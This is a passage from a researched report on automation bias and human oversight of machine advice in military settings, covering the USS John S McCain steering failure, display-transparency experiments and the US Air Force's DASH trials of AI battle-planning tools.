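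The crew had learned very little about these controls. The chief petty officer responsible for training them had himself received thirty minutes to an hour of instruction. The lee helmsman and the supervisor had come from a cruiser with a different console, and the supervisor had no formal training on the new one. The written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control between stations. Reporters who built a replica of the console for ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* found that the Navy's technical manual did not mention the box that linked the shafts.

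According to the NTSB, if the helmsman had pressed the red button at the console when he first reported the problem, he would have regained steering and probably prevented the collision. But he thought the button sent control to the back of the ship, so he had no reason to press it while he was trying to steer from his own console.

The ten levels of automation described earlier do not capture this failure, because the steering was available to a person throughout. For more than two minutes that person was the lee helmsman, who did not know he had it, while the helmsman beside him turned a wheel that had no effect. A rule requiring human control would have been satisfied, at least formally.

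For a handover to be safe, the person giving up control and the person receiving it both need to know that it has moved, and the receiver needs to know the current rudder angle and whether the throttles are linked. Computer-assisted mode required the two sailors to agree on the transfer. In backup mode, they could have got much the same protection by saying aloud who had the steering and checking both screens, but only if someone had taught them to do so.

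### The return to physical throttles

When the Navy surveyed its crews about the controls after the collision, their most common request was for physical throttles, Rear Admiral Bill Galinis told an engineering conference in August 2019. He called the touchscreen controls "overly complex" and an example of "just because you can doesn't mean you should", USNI News reported in *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). The Navy planned to fit physical throttles to every destroyer with the touchscreen system, starting in summer 2020. Miller and colleagues reported that the work would take seven years, include 32 existing destroyers and also simplify the touchscreens.

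Physical throttle levers help more with the unlinked shafts than with the lost steering. The McCain's helmsman already had a physical wheel, and it did not show him that the neighbouring console had control of the steering. Preventing that mistake depends more on the steering mode, the display and training. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) includes recommendations on these, such as using computer-assisted steering except in emergencies, writing down the procedures for transferring control, and requiring sailors to show they can follow them.

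The Navy also sent its destroyers new instructions, warning that control could move by accident and telling captains to split steering and speed between two sailors whenever they used the system. Sanchez had ordered the same split, but the NTSB criticised him for making the change close to other ships. A captain can avoid this by making the change before entering traffic.

### Did the accident begin with the crew or the contract?

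The US Navy first publicly explained the collision on 1 November 2017, saying in *Navy Releases Collision Report for USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* (2017) that it "resulted primarily from complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance". The Navy also admitted that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, was properly trained to operate the console during a steering emergency.

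Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the search for causes should start much earlier, with how the military buys software. In *Machine Failing*, he extends his explanation of the Patriot shootdowns to military software in general. He blames the usual "waterfall" method, in which officials set the requirements first and operators try the product last. He expects this method to result in confusing controls, undiscovered dangers that appear only in real use, and faults that testers find too late to fix.

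He contrasts this with two older theories. According to normal accident theory, some accidents are unavoidable in very complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly. According to high reliability theory, an organisation can prevent them with experienced people and a strong safety culture. Ding thinks both theories give too little weight to what happens before the equipment enters service.

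The McCain collision fits his argument in several ways. Navy technicians sometimes disabled the touchscreen so that an accidental tap would not move the rudder. According to Ding, the Navy modernised the controls without consulting its own human factors experts, and touchscreen throttles conflicted with design principles those experts already held. The trouble was therefore foreseeable, which counts against treating the collision as a freak interaction. The captain's choice of backup mode removed a safeguard, which is awkward for high reliability theory because the theory holds that experienced operators' freedom to depart from standard procedures is a source of safety.

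The Navy's explanation still accounts for facts that Ding's does not. Sanchez rejected advice from three of his officers to post the larger team that ships use in narrow channels. According to The Maritime Executive's *USS McCain Collision*, the Navy concluded that the collision would have been unlikely had he posted it in time. Nobody questioned the helmsman's report that steering had failed. For these reasons the Hudson Institute's *What We Learned from the Navy's Collision Inquiries* calls the accident "a story of human failure" and traces it to the captain's judgement the day before.

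The captain distrusted his controls and was on his way to have them checked, which makes "complacency" and "over-confidence" odd words for him. He delayed the larger team to give his sailors more sleep, but the NTSB found that the bridge watch was still acutely fatigued. When a whole bridge team lacks the training to handle an emergency, the fault lies mainly with the organisation that sent them to sea. The NTSB similarly gave the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to poor training and inadequate procedures.

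One day after blaming the crew, the Navy published a broader review in which it acknowledged "known vulnerabilities" in how the system transferred steering and thrust, and criticised designers for adding automation to save money without considering its effect on operators. The Navy still charged Sanchez with homicide, but dropped the charge when he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The chief petty officer who had trained the crew also pleaded guilty to dereliction. The Navy also removed five more senior commanders, but Miller and colleagues found no known consequences for anyone who had developed or deployed the system.

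The NTSB's findings support Ding only in part. The board found that the touchscreen design made the crew's errors more likely, but it left the design out of its statement of probable cause. Ding's waterfall explanation is also harder to apply here, because Galinis said that no Navy specification covered bridge design, so shipbuilders had a lot of say in it. In Ding's theory, the problem is usually requirements that officials fixed too early, but in this case there seem to have been too few. Ding's more basic point, that sailors had little influence on the design, still holds.

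Feedback also failed after the system went to sea. The Navy's database of problems with major ship systems contained no report mentioning the system until 2018, although the McCain's officers had identified it as a major problem by March 2017. Crews usually restarted it and carried on. Consulting sailors during the design would not have fixed the way problems were reported once the system was in use.

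As a remedy, Ding proposes developing software in short cycles with constant input from users. His example is a flight-planning tool from Kessel Run, the US Air Force's own software unit, during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. When the number of flights overloaded the tool, the team fixed it within 12 hours with help from users in the air operations centre. This is encouraging, but it was one 17-day operation, and planners can work around a faulty schedule more easily than a crew can work around faulty steering. Frequent changes can also create the kind of confusion that harmed the McCain. Northrop Grumman kept improving the navigation system, so controls differed from ship to ship, and sailors had to relearn them.

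Ding's cases also cannot show how much the waterfall method raises the risk. It was the normal way to buy military software, so it also produced systems that never caused a disaster, and other destroyers used the same system for years without a major accident. His argument about what the Navy should do next is stronger. He found no evidence that sailors would help shape the redesigned controls. Surveys did give them a say in the decision to bring back throttles, but asking for throttles does not test whether the new console makes it obvious who is steering.

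## Experiments on how displays affect reliance on machine advice

Accident investigators can work out what a crew did with one display, but seldom what the same crew would have done with a better one. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by giving many people the same task, deliberately making some of the machine's advice wrong, and changing only what the screen shows. Most participants are students and members of the public because military crews are harder to recruit.

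### Counting two kinds of mistake

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a common design in which the participant makes a judgement, sees the machine's advice, and then makes a final judgement. The difference between the two judgements shows how much the advice influenced the participant.

When the answer is a number, researchers can express how far a person moves towards the machine's advice as a fraction, called the weight of advice. If a doctor first estimates 20 percent, the software suggests 40, and the doctor settles on 30, the weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.5. Pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) averaged 0.51, so they gave the software's estimate about as much weight as their own first estimate. They moved further towards the software's estimate under time stress.

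Whether a weight of 0.5 is good or bad depends on whether the advice was right. In a yes-or-no decision, a person can follow right advice, reject wrong advice, follow wrong advice or reject right advice. The last two are mistakes. Researchers usually count following wrong advice as automation bias, and rejecting right advice as "algorithm aversion" or disuse.

People can err by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting right advice, and a display can easily reduce one mistake by increasing the other. A banner reading "this system is often wrong", for example, would make people reject more advice of both kinds. Researchers therefore borrow two measures from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of right advice that a person accepts and F the share of wrong advice they accept. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve.

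- Sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), measures how well the person tells right advice from wrong.
- Bias, c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], measures the general leaning. Negative values mean a tendency to agree.

Suppose one reviewer accepts 84 percent of right advice and 50 percent of wrong advice, while another accepts 69 percent and 31 percent. Both have a d′ of about 1, meaning they distinguish right advice from wrong equally well. The second catches more errors only because she rejects more advice overall, including almost twice as much of the right advice. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each mistake is, which is very different for an airliner and an incoming missile.

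These measures leave out errors of omission, in which someone fails to act when no warning appears, because most experiments offer advice on every trial. Questionnaires about trust are also a poor substitute for observing what people do. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it carried an AI label, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice.

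### Aircraft identification in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a simplified military task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify it.

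In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the recommendation was right, whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. For AI advice, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. In Horowitz and Kahn's fitted model, the chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. They attribute the middle group's higher rate to overconfidence, since people who know a little about AI may be impressed by it without seeing its limits.

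Reliance on the AI also varied with skill at the task. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers to follow AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores. The description of the AI's testing substantially affected only people who already trusted AI more than average.

Switching is not the same as automation bias, because people who are nearly guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser described as having had "extensive testing". Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. They did not know that the advice was right only about half the time, however the adviser was described. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who is willing to defer to AI than of who defers too much.

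The upper end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. Military instructors could reasonably conclude that a short introduction to AI may increase deference, but not that an advanced course will correct it.

### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The paper describes the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

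The analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of all these trials and the public in 9.0 percent. In the trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background and other differences. Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young public sample switched about equally often for both.

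The two groups appeared equally likely to reject right advice, at 44.4 percent of trials for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. That conclusion is doubtful because the figures seem to include too many trials. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 trials. The analysis includes 516, although it was supposed to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, which should have removed roughly half of them. The 44.4 percent therefore probably counts as rejections many trials in which a cadet answered correctly, the AI agreed and the cadet kept the answer.

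The finding about wrong advice is more secure, though it rests on only 20 mistakes by cadets. It also does not show that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers from one course, they scored 77 percent in practice compared with the public's 52 percent, and they took the test three years after the public did, when chatbots had become familiar. Adjusting for practice scores accounts for only some of these differences. Cadets are also not experienced officers, and Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the test with sergeants and mid-career officers.

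### What the machine is doing, why, and what it expects

People can judge advice better if they know where it came from. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed a model of what a machine should show its operator, which they called situation awareness-based agent transparency. It has three levels:

1. What the machine is doing, including its goal, its current state and its plan.
2. Why it is doing so, including the reasons and constraints behind the plan.
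3. What it expects to happen, including the chance of failure and its own uncertainty.

The levels correspond to the three parts of situation awareness. For a robot carrying supplies, the first level might be "moving to the rally point by the east road", the second "the west road is quicker but exposed", and the third "arrival in 20 minutes with a third of the battery left".

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the model with participants who directed several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Participants did eight missions with the first level of information, eight with the first two levels and eight with all three. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because the agent had not accounted for outside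 information such as intelligence or the commander's intent.

Performance and trust rose with each level of transparency, while workload and response time did not. Participants also became better at accepting the right plans and rejecting the wrong ones, according to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of research on the model. The review describes how Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment but separated uncertainty from other predictions. Performance was again best with the most information, but this time people took longer to decide.

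Both experiments used college students, and the agent was wrong far more often than an armed force would tolerate, but the cause of its errors is realistic. For example, a planning tool may lack the information that the commander wants to keep a bridge standing. If its display lists the constraints behind a plan, an officer can notice that this one is missing. The later version of Chen's model adds communication from the officer to the machine, so the officer can tell it to drop or add a constraint.

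### Reasons help people accept good advice

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) separated the two kinds of mistake. In the experiment, 131 students each made 200 choices between two unmanned vehicles, weighing speed, fuel use and how easily an enemy might spot the vehicle. They had up to 25 seconds for each choice and received advice that was right 75 percent of the time.

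For half the choices, a basic display showed how the software ranked these factors by importance. For the other half, charts also showed how it had scored each vehicle and the effects it predicted from conditions such as rain. The table gives the averages for students who saw no confidence labels.

| | Basic display | Display with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
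| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload rating, from 1 to 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 |

The reasons saved students time and effort, and students accepted more good advice. But they caught almost no more of the bad advice, even though the charts contained the evidence. For example, when the software had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the chart had no rain symbol above the relevant bar. To catch the error, a student had to look at the map and notice that the symbol was missing from the chart.

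These averages imply that students chose correctly about 82 percent of the time with the basic display and 87 percent with the one that gave reasons. The same group was correct in 84 percent of practice trials without advice. The comparison is rough because practice came first, but advice without much explanation seems to have made students a little faster without making them more accurate.

Other experiments on the same kind of task suggest that showing people the reasons for a machine's advice helps only under some conditions. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, found that extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, reasons helped people reject wrong advice from a less reliable adviser but not from a highly reliable one.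 The paper concludes that people may not have studied the highly reliable adviser's reasons closely enough. This is a problem for military use, because armed forces will try to field highly reliable advisers.

The effort of checking an explanation may matter more than the amount of explanation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task alone. An officer can easily check a missile warning that shows the track's speed beside the normal range for an aircraft, but would have to read forty intelligence reports to check a fluent summary of them.

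### Confidence scores and old reports

Half of the students in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment also saw the software labeled as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew that "highly" meant 90 percent and "somewhat" meant 60 percent. The labels were accurate, but they did not improve the students' overall accuracy or speed.

The students used the confidence labels. They rejected about 74 percent of wrong advice when the label showed moderate confidence, but only 64 percent when it showed high confidence. They also accepted less of the good advice that carried the weaker label, and took longer over it. The labels changed when the students were cautious, but did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong.

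Earlier experiments on showing people a system's confidence had mixed results. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on aircraft icing, in which pilots followed bad advice less often when a display kept them updated on the system's confidence. However, many of the pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was right. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of housing estimates in which confidence scores improved trust calibration. In another experiment, on classifying images of coloured dots, showing confidence as percentages or odds made no difference.

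A confidence score is also only as good as the machine's estimate of its own reliability. The experimenters could make their labels accurate because they decided in advance which advice would be wrong. A classifier facing an unfamiliar aircraft, or an enemy trying to deceive it, may give wrong advice with a high confidence score, and the students were least careful with that kind of advice.

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of showing people how old information is. At the US Army Research Laboratory, 60 participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles while watching for enemies and answering messages. A software agent proposed 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. One group saw only the proposals. A second also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third saw the reason and the age of the report, such as one hour.

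The group that saw reasons accepted fewer wrong proposals than the group without them, and reported no more workload. Participants who also saw the age of the report accepted wrong proposals about as readily as those who had no reasons, and they trusted the agent more than the group with reasons alone. In a second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route. Reasons then made little difference, and the age of the report again seemed to encourage people to accept wrong proposals.

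Wright and colleagues attribute their result to ambiguity. An hour-old report of fog may be out of date or still accurate, and the display did not help participants work out which. Displays should still show the age of data, because an officer cannot question a report for being old without knowing its age. A better display would also show what the age implies, for instance "fog report one hour old; fog here usually clears within 40 minutes", or withhold the recommendation until someone obtains a newer report. People easily overlook a date or warning shown without its implications, as the unheeded data warnings before the strike on a school at Minab suggest.

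None of these experiments tested the effect of naming the source of the data separately from the reasons. A source label could show users when two reports that seem to confirm each other come from the same sensor.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A designer can hold back the machine's recommendation until the user has recorded a judgement. This is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can continue. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in tasks with a single decision, such steps have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have.

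Forcing does not always work. The same review cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They did worst with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the people a designer most wants to help.

Horowitz and Kahn's participants, like the cadets, all identified the aircraft before they saw any advice, so neither experiment can show how much judging first protected participants from bad advice. If it did protect them, the cadets' 8 percent error rate is too low an estimate for a console that labels a track as hostile before the operator has looked at it.

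The main drawback of having operators make a judgment before they see the machine's answer is the time it takes. An identification in these experiments took up to 10 seconds, which a planning cell can easily spare. A Patriot crew with a minute available might also have time, but not during a mass missile attack. Operators also need enough evidence and skill to form an opinion. Otherwise, guessing first adds delay without providing a check on the machine.

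Most of this research concerns a single label or choice, but military staffs increasingly receive plans and summaries written by language models. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) offers more relevant evidence on current AI, although its tasks were civilian. In the experiment, 214 people used a language model for writing tasks such as analysing product reviews. The model produced a plan and a draft, and some participants had to answer short questions about the plan before they could review the draft.

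One group answered questions about what the plan took for granted. Another answered "what if" questions about how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group answered both sets, and a control group answered none. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental load. Asking both sets was no better and may have been worse. But participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a headquarters that relied on its staff's preference might well choose the less effective set.

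Ghosh and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the steps that reduced overreliance most were the ones users found most frustrating. Officers under pressure will click through a frustrating step if the software lets them. Asking them two or three questions about a plan's assumptions seems reasonable when the operation takes a day to prepare, but someone has to read their answers.

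People also need to be able to say that they do not know. In the first two studies of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants without AI withheld an answer 36 percent of the time in one study and 44 percent in the other. Participants who could consult an AI almost never did, and rewarding accuracy did not bring the rate back up. In aircraft identification, "unknown" is often the correct answer and gives the crew a reason to keep looking, so a display that asks for a first judgement should offer it as plainly as "friendly" and "hostile".

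Conversation may also help, because an officer can ask a language model to compare options or answer an objection. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?*, such exchanges can improve reliance compared with a fixed explanation, but can also lead people to follow the AI when it is wrong. The model that gave the advice also answers the officer's questions, so if it has misread a report, its answers can justify the mistake at length.

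### Alarms

Displaying a system's reasons and confidence scores does not help someone who is looking elsewhere. The National Academies note that people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and outside the centre of their vision. Automation makes people more likely to miss such events because it frees them to do other work. Greater transparency helps only after something, such as an alarm, has drawn their attention to the system.

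Crews learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. Graded alarms partly address this by adding a level such as "potentially too high" between "ok" and "too high". Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments in which graded alarms led to better results than two-state alarms, probably because people could judge how likely a real problem was. However, an operator who takes "potentially" seriously has to stop and look.

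Grading an alarm does not help when it fails to sound. An operator who has heard the alarm work a hundred times will probably take silence to mean that nothing is wrong, and this assumption is more reasonable the more reliable the alarm is. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Crews therefore need a visible sign that the alarm is working and occasional practice with one that has failed.

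### The arithmetic of review

A headquarters that receives many recommendations may have people check each one. How much this helps depends on the error rate, the reviewers' skill, the evidence they see and the time they have. The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements of any real system.

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 2 percent are wrong. If reviewers catch half of the 20 errors, 10 get through. A second group that works from separate evidence and also catches half would reduce this to five.

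If the errors come from a faulty record, such as a database that lists a clinic as a barracks, reviewers who see only that record will find that the recommendation matches it. They will pass nearly all 20 errors, and so will a second group using the same screen.

One reviewer who handles 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours without a break has about 86 seconds for each. If twenty reviewers split the work, they have about 29 minutes for each. That may be enough to find a recent photograph or telephone someone who knows the area, but the extra time doesn't help if they spend it rereading the faulty record.

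Reviewers also reject good recommendations. The students with the basic display accepted 85 percent of right advice and rejected 72 percent of wrong advice. At those rates, reviewers would catch about 14 of the 20 errors but also reject 147 of the 980 sound recommendations. With reasons on the screen, they would reject only 88 sound recommendations and catch about 15 errors, which would save work but barely improve safety.

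Even then, about six of every seven rejections would be mistaken. A commander who saw those figures might think the reviewers were obstructive and press them to approve more. The reviewers might come to agree after a week in which nearly every recommendation they doubted turned out to be sound. They would then catch fewer errors, which is a reason to expect people who meet an error only once in 50 cases to catch fewer than 14 or 15.

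### From the laboratory to combat

The percentages in these experiments should not be used to predict behavior on a warship or in a targeting cell. Some features of the laboratory probably make people look worse than trained crews would. Most participants had no professional stake in the result and very little practice (only five rounds in the aircraft experiments). The cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, and the earlier comparison of students with licensed nuclear operators is another reason not to assume that professionals behave like students.

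Other features make the laboratory easier than combat. The advice was wrong in a quarter to a half of cases, which keeps people alert. Tatasciore and colleagues told students after every choice whether they and the software had been right, whereas a targeting cell may learn of a mistake weeks later or never. Wright and colleagues' simulation paused once a participant had acknowledged a proposal, so the decision had no time limit. In most of the experiments, a careful participant could find the error using the information on the screen. The experiments also did not include enemies feeding the machine false data or participants who had been awake for 20 hours.

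The participants also worked alone, whereas a soldier learns how far to trust a system from instructors, colleagues and orders, as Patriot crews did before 2003. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the result will be bad even if no individual is biased. They suggest testing this with teams.

Differences between displays are more likely to carry over to military command than the exact percentages are. Students are not the only people who find it hard to notice that something is missing from a chart, and time pressure is worse in combat than in a pathology laboratory. But a display's benefits are less certain to carry over than its weaknesses, because a busy officer may never open the panel that gives the reasons for the machine's advice.

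An armed force could get better evidence by planting known errors in its own exercises and counting how many its staff catch. If staff catch 10 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 27 to 73 percent. Narrowing that range would take hundreds of planted errors. At a realistic rate of one error in 50 recommendations, the exercises would need tens of thousands of recommendations. Planting errors more often would make staff more suspicious than they would be in war.

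## AI planning tools and the work of the staff

Unlike the participants in most of those experiments, a staff has to combine aircraft, weapons, fuel and timing into a plan that works as a whole. Since April 2025 the US Air Force has been testing AI tools for this with its own personnel, in trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The published results cover how fast the software plans and how many of its plans would work, but contain much less on whether officers notice the plans that wouldn't.

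### Three sprints in Las Vegas

The Air Force divides command and control into 52 choices, and each DASH sprint in 2025 dealt with one part of this set. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes the second sprint, in July. Six companies, anonymous at the Air Force's request, and a team of Air Force programmers had two weeks to write software for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons from consoles. The programmers tested their tools in 45-minute simulations, often sitting next to the users.

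The July task was to pick the best available weapon for a target. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, said this could mean combining a weapon on one aircraft with a second weapon on another, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link. The software took in the order and data about the battle and returned a ranked list of options, often with reasons.

In September, British and Canadian personnel joined the Americans for the third sprint, and the tools had to produce complete courses of action. For a bomber, that meant a route and the supporting refuelling, reconnaissance and attacks on air defences. The table gives the main figures that Air Force officers have made public.

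| Sprint | Task | Software | People | Quality of the plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Suggest actions within limits such as the rules of engagement | Seven times faster than people | No time given | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2, July | Match weapons to targets | 10 options in about 8 seconds | 3 options in about 16 minutes | Error rate similar to people's |
| DASH 3, September | Produce complete courses of action | Under a minute | About 19 minutes | Best tool 97% workable, people 48% |

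The speed-up in DASH 2 depends on how it is measured. Comparing the machines' eight seconds with the staff's 16 minutes gives a factor of 120. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compares the time per option and gets about 400. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the sprints, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster. His figure may cover more of the work. If it includes the time a person takes to read the list and choose, it is the most useful of the three to a commander.

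Ohlund also said that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem. A battle manager with three minutes for each problem would have 0.6 seconds to read each solution. In practice people will read the top of the list, so the software's ranking will largely determine which solutions they consider.

### Plans that would not work

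Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on Ohlund's team, was more cautious about DASH 2 than the Air Force's press release of a few days earlier. He said the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that paired a target with an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can blind the weapon's sensor. Mohan said the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message, and he thought the Air Force could organise its data better.

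Mistakes like choosing the infrared weapon are hard to catch because everything on the screen looks plausible. The target is real and the aircraft is in range. To reject the plan, someone has to know how that weapon finds its target and remember to consider the weather.

According to Ohlund, a single correction to one company's algorithm would have raised the share of sound recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90. One flaw was therefore spoiling about a fifth of the recommendations. Asking that tool for more options would have done little to protect a user, since many of those options would have had the same flaw.

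### The best tool and the average crew

The machines appear to have done much better in DASH 3. In the official account on DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service, Ohlund says the tools produced courses of action in under a minute and that 97 percent of those from the best tool were viable and tactically valid. According to an article in War on the Rocks, this score measures whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and available forces. A plan could pass that test and still be a bad idea, for instance by using scarce missiles on a minor target.

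The 97 percent is also the score of the best of seven tools, while the 48 percent covers the human plans in general, so the best human crew might have scored well above that. The Air Force did not say how the other six tools scored, how many plans the judges looked at or who the judges were.

Ohlund gave most of the other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages. It ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, including their chances of defeating a given target. The winning company had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written passages into a form its program could use. A headquarters in combat would have to do that work continuously, on reports that arrive late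 or contradict one another.

The people had one hour to solve problems that spanned air, sea, space and cyberspace, though most had trained only for air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They worked with unclassified imitations of their usual networks and data, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. Ohlund said that the computer does not forget, whereas many of the people forgot or misremembered what they had read.

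A gap of 49 points is still too large for these conditions alone to explain. Software given clean data probably beats tired people at satisfying many constraints under time pressure, a problem staffs often face. The result is weaker evidence about the mistakes Claude described. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield by hand. It therefore did little to test whether the software had learned to account for clouds.

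The headline comparison also leaves out the arrangement the Air Force wants, a person using the tool. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the machine's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. She was describing how complete a plan was, not the share of plans that would work. Neither percentage is as useful as knowing how long officers took to complete such plans and how often they got them right. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use, and that producing courses of action was one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

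### Joining the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force joined three of these functions in a two-week experiment called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). One tool recommended what could be done about a target, the next ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and a third added the supporting forces. Different companies had built the tools. According to *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force Research Laboratory wrote a program to pass data between them and gave them all the same screen layout. Space Force personnel worked at the consoles for the first time.

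Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, but could do five or six in that time with the tool. By then the team also had a week's practice, and the programmers sitting behind it had been changing the software to suit the team. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysis of the data was continuing, so the claim of faster decisions rests on "initial trends" and remarks like Sochia's.

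Errors can compound when tools are linked, which the single sprints could not show. If three tools are each right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be right only 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A person who checks between stages can stop an early mistake from spreading, but checking uses up some of the time saved. The shared screen layout spares operators from learning three programs, but if it hides which company's tool produced which part of the plan, they cannot learn which tool to doubt.

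Another sprint followed in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that software measured runs with and without the tools in real time. This is the right comparison, but Henley gives no figures. Ohlund said later experiments would set ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, where it will be harder to score solutions as viable or not.

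### From building an estimate to questioning one

Officers who start from a machine's plan do a different job, and the change is easiest to see in the running estimate that each staff section keeps for the commander. For example, a logistics officer who builds the fuel part of a brigade's estimate by hand collects reports from three battalions, notices that one is a day old and telephones for a new one. She asks the transport company when its tankers will be back and learns that they depend on a single bridge. She tells the commander that the brigade can attack at dawn but will have to halt by noon if the bridge is lost.

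Software could read the same reports and display "fuel sufficient for 14 hours", updated every minute. The officer would no longer have to collect the information, and her job would be to ask how old the reports are, what the figure assumes about the tankers and what would change it. She would have more time for those questions, but there would be no telephone call to tell her about the bridge. She would have to notice that the display leaves it out, just as the students had to spot a factor missing from the software's chart.

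The War on the Rocks article presents this shift, from building the analysis to questioning it, as the main effect of AI on staff work. It also warns that better models may make that questioning harder, because a weak assumption is more difficult to spot in a coherent argument.

A wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025 suggests how the questioning can fail. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a team of staff officers with access to Donovan, a Scale AI product then running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Instructors at first discouraged the team from using it. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution and got one that looked sound but ignored resource limits. The players took thirty minutes to see the flaw. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

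Wilcox and Metcalf rightly call their evidence anecdotal, since no second team played the same game without the software. People also anchor on bad first drafts from colleagues. Still, the team made a mistake about a constraint that its members understood well once they looked at it.

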